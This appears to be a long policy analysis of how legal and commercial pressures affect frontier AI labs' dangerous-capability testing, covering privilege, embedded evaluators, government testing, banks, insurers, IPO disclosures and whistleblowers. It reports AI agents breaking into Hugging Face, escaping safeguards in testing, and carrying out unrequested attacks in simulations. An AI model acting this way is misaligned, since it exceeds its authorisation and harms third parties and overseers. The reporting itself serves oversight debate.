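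Judges have scrutinized such arrangements after data breaches. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, when an intruder took data on about 100 million people in 2019. The bank's law firm then signed a letter asking Mandiant to do much the same work but report to the lawyers. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers suing it. The court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit, and noted that about fifty employees and four regulators had received it.

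A dangerous-capability evaluation would run into the same problem. Labs' safety frameworks commit them to testing before release, and California now requires large developers to publish a summary of the results, so a judge could easily conclude that the lab would have run the test anyway. The retailer Target largely avoided this problem after its 2013 data breach by having two Verizon teams investigate in parallel, one of them for its lawyers. A judge let Target withhold most of that team's work. A lab that copied Target could run a limited test for its system card and a thorough one for its lawyers, and readers of the card would see only the limited one.

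Keeping the searching test secret would limit how the lab could use it. Engineers can't fix a danger they haven't heard about, and each engineer who gets the report for ordinary work on the model weakens the claim that the lab wanted it for legal advice. Privilege is therefore strongest for the results the lab has acted on least, which would also look worst if they came out. Privilege also protects the report but not the facts in it, so under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) a prosecutor could ask an engineer in front of a grand jury what the model did. And a lab that wants to show a jury how carefully it tested, as it would have to under Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence, must hand over the test.

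Privilege doesn't cover communications that further a crime or fraud. Cigarette companies tested that limit for decades. In 1998 a Minnesota court ordered them to release about 39,000 documents they had withheld as privileged. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies' lawyers had told scientists which research to do and had made baseless claims of privilege. Some of the documents were decades old when they came out, so even a bad claim of privilege can keep a danger secret for a long time.

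There is no public evidence that any frontier lab routes its dangerous-capability tests through lawyers, though a lab that did so would leave few traces. Criminal investigations would make the practice easier to defend, because a test that lawyers order after a subpoena really is preparation for litigation.

### Contractors who need permission to publish

Labs also pay companies to test their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a lab's contract with an evaluation firm that can bar the firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the lab's consent. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so under such a contract the lab largely decides what the public learns.

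The largest announced contract of this kind is Anthropic's with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the company with access to its staff and systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the labs they assess. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. A firm with a large partnership to protect has reasons to soften bad news even if nobody asks it to.

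Using a contractor is a poor way to hide test results, however. Contractors have little reason to fight a subpoena for a client, and their employees can testify. Courts also generally treat a company as knowing what its agents learn while working for it, so a lab that told a contractor not to send it the results would probably still count as knowing them, and might look wilfully blind as well. If the lab hired the contractor through a law firm, it would face the same problem as Capital One.

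A cautious lab would gain more by limiting the contractor's assignment. It could ask for two weeks of work on a version of the model that still refuses dangerous requests. The contractor would honestly report that the model did badly, and the result would carry a respected firm's name despite the weak elicitation. The contractor might know the test was too weak and say nothing, since the lab decides whether to hire it again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

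### METR and Apollo Research inside the labs

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research depend on the labs less for money but just as much for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

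Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let embedded evaluators publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly pledged to match Anthropic. But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

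A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

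METR published its first assessment under these terms on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it opens by describing the redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public and other researchers know what it concluded and roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. A grand jury could get the missing passages from either organisation, so redactions like these do little to protect a lab from prosecution.

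Anthropic has an ordinary reason to exclude privileged material from METR's access, because showing a lawyer's document to an outsider usually ends the privilege. But if Anthropic ever had its lawyers direct a test, METR's staff would have no right to see the report. They could still notice that an expected test was missing, run it themselves or ask the engineers about it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

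Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR has the best terms. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Biology trials are among the easiest tests for a lab to drop, and SecureBio is the evaluator best placed to notice a missing one, but Anthropic could stop it from publishing that finding. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving the group more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

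OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and will set its own priorities within that run.

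Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This rule matters more to a criminal lawyer than the redactions do, because an attestation is a company statement that prosecutors can use against the company. An engineer's remark in a meeting could also count as evidence, but the company could dispute it more easily. For each finding that needs an attestation, OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide whether to confirm in writing something that might later help a prosecutor. If they refuse, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

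The assessments OpenAI has announced so far concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They are directly relevant to the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they would not show whether OpenAI had cut back its biology trials.

Outside evaluators learn a lot from lab employees, who may hesitate to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make it harder for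 an evaluator to learn that someone had quietly weakened a test.

Evaluators can't protect lab employees from prosecutors by promising them confidentiality. Boston College researchers recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland on the understanding that the tapes would stay sealed while the speakers lived. British police investigating a 1972 murder requested the tapes under a treaty with the United States, and in 2012 an American appeals court rejected the researchers' attempt to block the subpoenas. A later ruling reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over. METR has asked labs to allow private interviews with staff, and a grand jury could read the notes from those interviews.

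Evaluators also put pressure on themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, acknowledged that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. The concern is reasonable, and it can affect a report without a lab ever raising it.

### Government testers in Washington and London

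Governments also test frontier models, under agreements that labs can leave. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results that winter. The memorandums that the British government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not legally binding.

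In May 2026 the American institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes all five agreements as voluntary. None of the five was with Meta. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft made a similar agreement with the British institute.

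Labs often give the American testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of models that the companies had not released. The announcement doesn't name those models or specify who may publish, what the labs can keep confidential, or whether the centre can pass results to the Justice Department.

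The last omission matters because federal prosecutors and the centre both belong to the executive branch. A federal prosecutor could probably get a test report by asking the centre for it, unless the agreement forbids that. A state attorney general is more likely to be investigating a lab in 2026 but would have more trouble getting the report, since federal agencies can usually refuse a state court's subpoena. The state could still demand the lab's own copy.

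Labs have given the government their models anyway. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement after the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, while two lawsuits between the company and the Trump administration were unresolved. A company that feared its test results above all else would hardly have given an unreleased model to a government it was fighting in court. But the agreements bring business advantages, such as a good reputation with federal customers, and the labs may have thought this administration was unlikely to prosecute anyone over AI.

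The public learns less from the American tests than it used to. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head and was reporting informally to a White House office. Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models on 3 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or a starting date, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)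 found it still unpublished on 10 September.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still publishes. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes the institute's 28 September report on a pre-release version of Astra, which it tested with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. In a fully simulated environment, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

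Those figures would interest a prosecutor more than a cyber-range score. A cyber range shows that a model can break in when told to, while this test shows how often it does so without being told to, which is close to the conduct in the invented hospital case. OpenAI could answer that nobody was hurt in a simulation and that its customers get the model with the filters on. The institute published its report 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Prosecutors can read it without a subpoena, and it puts every other developer of agents on notice too. An American prosecutor who wanted the institute's unpublished files would have to ask the British government for them, under the same treaty that British police used in the Boston College case.

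But no statute gives the British institute power to demand a model before release, so a lab that disliked the Astra report could send its next model late or withhold it.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's bill

Two further plans would give outsiders a more regular role in testing. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the agreement of 29 September as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The one-page agreement does not explain how outside reviews should work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Committees of their boards "will aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

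The board committees may do more than the auditors to limit what executives can claim not to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving boards and executives the full report and outsiders a summary or redacted version. An executive who had received the full report could not later plead ignorance, and one who had arranged not to receive it would have to explain that to a court. The accord doesn't require auditors to report this way, and a company might replace a voluntary auditor who did so the following year.

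Anthropic has proposed making much of this compulsory. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Anthropic declined to say how widely it had circulated the draft or how lawmakers had responded.

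If the fine for ignoring it were large enough, a duty to test would stop labs from skipping tests to preserve defensive ignorance. Bloomberg's account of the bill doesn't give the size of the fine. The power to block a release would also give labs a new reason to prefer mild results, because an alarming one could now keep a product off the market as well as strengthen a prosecutor's case. The independent evaluators would therefore have to check how thoroughly the lab had tested. If they only confirmed that a test had taken place, the bill would lead to more tests but weaker ones.

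Some senators have considered a less specific rule. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that negotiators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A lab without test records would struggle to supply that proof.

### Protecting the people who test

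An outside evaluator who probes a model without the lab's permission breaches the lab's terms of use and could, in a bad case, face liability under the federal hacking statute. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that statute, but this policy is easier to withdraw than a law and doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. The AI Agent Accountability Act's offence for operators might also apply to evaluators, since they run the agents they test. If an agent escaped from a nonprofit's test network, the nonprofit could be prosecuted.

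Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators, which would shield them from liability if they met set conditions. Brundage and colleagues want the same for good-faith safety research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap" in which a victim would have nobody to sue. Such rules would protect an evaluator who sealed the test environment properly, but not one who left a route to the internet. The proposal has few obvious opponents, since evaluators rarely profit from the model and have no product to hide.

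Protecting the labs is more contentious. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, but not from other liability under statutes such as consumer-protection law.

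The objection to protecting certified labs from lawsuits over customers' misuse is that it would protect careless labs too. A lab might satisfy its certifier without being careful, and certifiers competing for labs' business would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before 2008 and gave high grades to bad mortgage securities. People harmed by a customer's misuse would also lose their claim against the company with the most money.

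Ball has a reply to each part of this. The government would oversee the certifying bodies, and his plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. In exchange for protection, labs would have to meet a higher standard than they do now. The protection would cover only misuse by customers, so a lab would probably still face a lawsuit if its agent hacked into a hospital without being told to, or if the lab made false claims about safety. The reply is persuasive about the legal terms but less so about the certifiers, because effective oversight depends on whether the government would withdraw a certifier's authority when its customers were America's most valuable companies.

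Ball's plan would leave criminal law alone, so it wouldn't remove the fear that a test result could help convict an executive. A legislature would have to protect the result itself to do that, as Congress did for road safety surveys. In the 1970s Congress paid states to survey their dangerous roads and repair them. The states feared that crash victims would use the surveys to sue over hazards not yet fixed, and Congress eventually barred courts from ordering the surveys' release or admitting them as evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), after Ignacio Guillen, whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State, sought the county's file on it. The Court held that the ban covered papers the county had compiled to apply for federal money, but not accident reports the sheriff had collected for his own purposes.

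Congress thus accepted, at least for public authorities, that people look less hard for hazards when what they find can be used against them. It acted on the states' complaints, not on any measurement of how many surveys they had skipped. Guillen's case also shows that such a rule can hurt the people who sue. His lawyers could not use the document that best showed what the county knew, although without the protection the county might never have written it.

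The same rule for AI labs would go too far, because it would also protect a lab that found an alarming result, did nothing and released the model. The Environmental Protection Agency has handled a similar problem by making protection depend on what the company does next. Under a policy dating from 1995, a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it and corrects it can escape most penalties, and the agency won't recommend prosecuting it. The company normally has 21 days to report the violation and 60 days to correct it. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations cause serious harm don't qualify, and individual managers can still face charges.

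An AI version could protect a lab that reported a dangerous capability to a government institute and either fixed it or held the model back. This would encourage testing more than a defence at trial would, because a written rule with deadlines is easier to rely on than a jury. It would help least with the worst dangers. A factory usually knows how to stop a leak, but a lab may find a capability that nobody knows how to safeguard, and it could then qualify for protection only by keeping the model off the market until someone found a way.

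## Pressure from customers, insurers, investors and staff

Outside evaluators and government testers mostly work on terms that the labs accept. Customers, insurers, investors and employees have more leverage, because a frontier lab needs their money or their work. Testing became worthwhile for the invented lab once its losses passed about $1.4 billion, and these groups are the most likely source of such losses. But a group can punish a lab for neglecting its tests only if it cares about the results and can find out that a test was bad.

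### Corporate and government buyers

Large business customers could hurt a lab badly by leaving. They provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year (PitchBook, 2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* attributes about a fifth of the revenue to two clients. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), so losing those two clients for those six months would have cost it roughly $3.3 billion in sales.

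Most of these customers ask about things that have little to do with weapons or escapes, such as how the lab protects their data, who can log in, and who pays if the product infringes someone's copyright. Banks have to ask more, because in 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator told them to check the models they rely on, including those they buy, and to get test results from the vendor showing that the product works as expected. A lab can meet that request with accuracy figures, without running a biology trial.

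In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain a model card, system card or similar document from the vendor, in order to check for political bias. A lab that wants government business therefore has a reason to keep publishing cards, but the instruction doesn't require agencies to judge how rigorously the lab tested its model on a cyber range.

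The biggest public dispute between a lab and a government buyer was about restrictions on use. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing a ban on its products across the federal government, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. There is no public record of an agency dropping a lab because it tested too little.

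Cloud platforms are better placed to judge a lab's testing, since they sell other companies' models and employ people who can test them. The Verge reported in August 2025 that Microsoft was running its own adversarial tests on Grok 4 before offering it widely, after xAI's chatbot praised Hitler the month before. xAI published its late model card that month. Microsoft may have asked for it, but public criticism and the new European rules would explain the timing equally well. Platforms also have mixed motives, because some invest in the labs and a shareholder can lose money by exposing a weak test. Anthropic, for example, planned to sell shares privately to Google and Microsoft when it went public.

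### The banks that restricted AI agents

American banks reacted more visibly than any other customers in 2026. In October several were blocking outside AI agents from their customers' accounts. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, some customers had given assistants their banking passwords, and some agents had then reportedly tried things nobody had asked them to do. Nobody has confirmed that a customer lost money. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes that the banks also had a commercial motive, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account elsewhere that pays more interest.

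The restrictions banks put on their own agents are better evidence of worry about the models. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks acted because OpenAI's models had escaped during testing. They limited how long an agent can run, blocked its access to passwords and separated test environments from the systems used in daily banking. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face break-in had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. A fuller version of the story, Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, adds that no bank had suffered such an incident, but several had set up teams to study how the models got past their restrictions.

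A lab loses money when a bank delays adopting its new model, so this is real pressure, although the claim about adoption rests on one anonymous source. But the banks were responding to a break-in, and they did so by containing the agents, and a bank that assumes any agent might misbehave has little use for the lab's test report.

Banks have made a more specific request of the labs, that a human authorise any money leaving an account. In IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, describes working with AI providers to ensure this. Customers can enforce this kind of demand because they can test the product themselves, as a bank can when a lab claims that its agent always asks first.

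### Insurers

Insurers have sometimes included safety checks with their coverage. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. It could do this profitably because explosions were common enough for the company to learn what caused them.

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion that can apply to directors' and officers' policies, which pay executives' legal costs. Some specialist firms assess an AI product before they insure it, but they mainly cover businesses against a chatbot's mistakes, for sums far smaller than the damage from a disaster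 involving a frontier model.

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers can't make testing a condition of cover they won't sell, and no lab seems to have disclosed that an insurer required a dangerous-capability evaluation.

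Even where a lab can buy cover, the insurer's questions may discourage testing. An insurer can usually cancel a policy if the applicant hid a known danger, and many policies exclude claims over problems the customer knew about when the cover began. A lab with an alarming test result therefore has to disclose it and may lose cover for that danger, while a lab that never ran the test can truthfully say it knows of no problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's premium problem would also recur at every renewal, because labs keep releasing new models.

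An insurer could avoid this by asking which tests the lab ran, how many attempts it made and which safeguards it switched off, and by charging more if the lab doesn't answer. The insurer would need its own specialists to judge the answers, as Hartford had its boiler engineers.

### Investors and the prospectus

A private company can commit fraud by lying to investors. A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors in Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed. Listing on a stock exchange increases the number of people who can sue and the number of statements they can sue over. Google and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft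 of its listing documents in June but had not decided when to list. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to list until next year.

A company that wants to list must file a registration statement, known as Form S-1, which includes a section on risks. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or misleads readers by leaving out an important fact, buyers of the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation, so they have a reason to ask what the tests found. Once the company is listed, its chief executive and finance chief must certify its regular reports, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. An executive who hid an alarming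 test result from shareholders could therefore be charged under a law that prosecutors already use.

The hidden fact has to be important to an investor. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh how likely the event is against how large it would be. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. A test result that raised the chance of a ruinous accident by half a percentage point would mean an expected loss of about $6.5 billion, which would be hard to dismiss as unimportant.

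In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over a security flaw that Google had concealed. Google discovered in March 2018 that the flaw, in its social network Google+, could have exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts. Legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google kept quiet. Alphabet told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 an appeals court let the main claims proceed, partly because a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has. The case supports the worry that legal fear leads companies to hide what they find. It also shows that concealment can cost more than the original problem, although Alphabet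 could easily afford the settlement.

Securities law is much less help if a lab never tests for dangerous capabilities, because a company can protect itself by disclosing what it doesn't know. Anthropic has done so at length. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. The New Republic quotes Anthropic as adding that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Both warnings are probably true, and would still be true if Anthropic tested less.

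A promise to investors makes it harder for a lab to stop testing. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, notes that Anthropic committed in its stock market filing to keep checking its models before release. Shareholders could argue that Anthropic had misled them if it quietly abandoned those checks, but it could weaken the checks without breaking its commitment.

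Shareholders are unlikely to insist on more testing. Anthropic devoted 93 pages to risks, including the possible end of humanity, and still sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts will treat the company as "slow and too safe" if OpenAI releases a stronger model first. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will largely keep control, so investors who disagreed with management could do little except sell or sue. That control also protects the founders from investors who want them to move faster.

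Shareholders of a Delaware company such as Anthropic can also sue directors for failing to monitor a central safety risk. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Shareholders seldom win these cases, but a lab's board that arranged not to see dangerous-capability results would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's.

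OpenAI's draft IPO filings may eventually show how it writes about such risks under legal pressure. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI wrote its June draft before the Hugging Face break-in, so once the drafts are public, readers can see what it changed afterwards.

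### Employees who can speak out

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to set up ways to report risks anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

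OpenAI had already conceded one of these points. In May, after Vox revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had earned if they criticised the company, OpenAI released former staff from those terms. This is the clearest evidence of staff changing a lab's conduct, but it took press coverage, and the change affected what people could say rather than which tests the lab ran.

Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. Amodei used nearly the same words in the title of his September essay, which promised embedded evaluators. The letter may have influenced him, but the Hugging Face break-in, also in July, gave him another reason. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

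Also in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly backed him. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. A lab that had stopped testing could not have given that answer. Nolan notes that a month later, in its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization". The State of AI, a small commentary site, argues that risk factors are legal representations, so a company can't easily use them to play down what its own researchers say in public. Comparing Anthropic's June draft with the October filing would show whether that acknowledgment was there before Coxon left.

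A finding that many researchers know about is hard to conceal. A cyber-range test needs people to build the network, run the model, read the transcripts and present the result to whoever decides on release. If each of *n* people who know has a 2% chance of disclosing it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five people and 64% for fifty. These figures assume that people decide independently, but real employees share an employer and a fear of dismissal, and one resignation can prompt others. Volkswagen's engineers kept their emissions cheating secret for nearly a decade, until university researchers' road tests led regulators to investigate.

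California's frontier AI act now protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass on the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter. An executive who had arranged for bad results not to reach her could still receive them through this channel. Anthropic's listing also gives its employees the federal protection for people who report securities fraud at public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case.

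All of this makes a result harder to hide once it exists. If the lab never runs the test, an employee can complain only that the test is missing, which would alarm a journalist less than a transcript. A lab that fears prosecution therefore has more reason to skip a test when its findings would be hard to hide.

### Researchers who fear prosecution

The same employees may become less useful as witnesses if they think they could be defendants. Researchers who fear prosecution can keep their opinions out of writing, ask a lawyer before recording a result, or find another job. The company's lawyers could offer them little reassurance, because they represent the company, whose interests may differ from the researcher's.

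Google is again the best evidence that people put less in writing when their company's lawyers worry about legal risk. In 2008, concerned about lawsuits, the company set its internal chats to delete by default. It also trained employees to be careful in writing, and some copied lawyers into messages that needed no legal advice. Judges in three antitrust cases criticised these practices between 2023 and 2025. The lawsuits were civil, and the practices lasted for years at a company that owns a frontier lab.

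Dangerous-capability testing leaves more traces than a business conversation because the software records what the model did. The engineer's judgement is easier to lose. A manager reading a log of 400 attempts can't tell from it that the model was close to succeeding, or that another week of work would probably have got it there. Managers need the engineer's remarks on these points, but a prosecutor would also be most interested in them. Without them, a lab could keep complete logs and still fail to understand its own results.

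Risk experts have resigned over a prosecution before. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over reassuring statements made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The head of the country's commission on major risks resigned the next day in protest, and others followed. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014. A cautious expert could still conclude from the original convictions that it is safer to warn people, or to say nothing.

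No one has measured whether the 2026 investigations have led evaluators at frontier labs to write less or leave. These evaluators are less exposed than the L'Aquila scientists, who advised the public directly. But few people are good at elicitation, and if some of them moved to universities, a lab's tests would get worse even though nobody had decided to weaken them.

### Where a reassuring document is enough

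Most shareholders, federal buyers who need a system card on file and corporate buyers who send questionnaires will accept a reassuring document. They don't see the test, and few of them could tell a strong one from a weak one. Staff who ran the test can tell, and so can a platform like Microsoft if it tries the model itself. Shareholders' lawyers can find out after a disaster, when a court lets them read the lab's files, so the fear of a lawsuit matters more than investors' questions beforehand.

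These pressures are also stronger for some dangers than for others. They are fairly strong for hacking and disobedient agents, because customers run agents on their own networks, see some of the failures and can buy from someone else. If a lab neglected these tests, a customer such as a bank would probably complain. The pressures are weak for biological weapons, because customers see no failures, insurers have no claims to learn from, and investors would find out about a problem only after a catastrophe. Only the lab's own specialists and any outside evaluators it admits can check those tests. If criminal exposure made the specialists cautious, there would be little commercial pressure on the lab to run its biology trials honestly.

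Large buyers could improve testing without a new law. A bank or cloud platform that spends hundreds of millions of dollars with a lab could ask for the details of elicitation that most system cards leave out, and write the answers into the contract. A false answer would then be a breach of contract and possibly fraud, and the lab would have to do the testing needed to give a good one.

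## What labs did after the investigations and lawsuits of 2026

Two states announced criminal investigations of frontier labs in 2026, Florida in April and Arizona in November. Between those announcements, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, state attorneys general demanded documents, and several labs admitted accidents of their own. This period is the first chance to see how labs test, and what they disclose, while prosecutors are investigating, although most of the legal pressure was civil.

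The table puts the legal events beside the labs' conduct.

| Date in 2026 | Legal event | Labs' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | Florida opens a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting | |
| 24 May to 22 June | | OpenAI's agents post thousands of messages on an outside wiki; OpenAI doesn't tell the public |
| June | Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman; New York subpoenas OpenAI for a group of states | |
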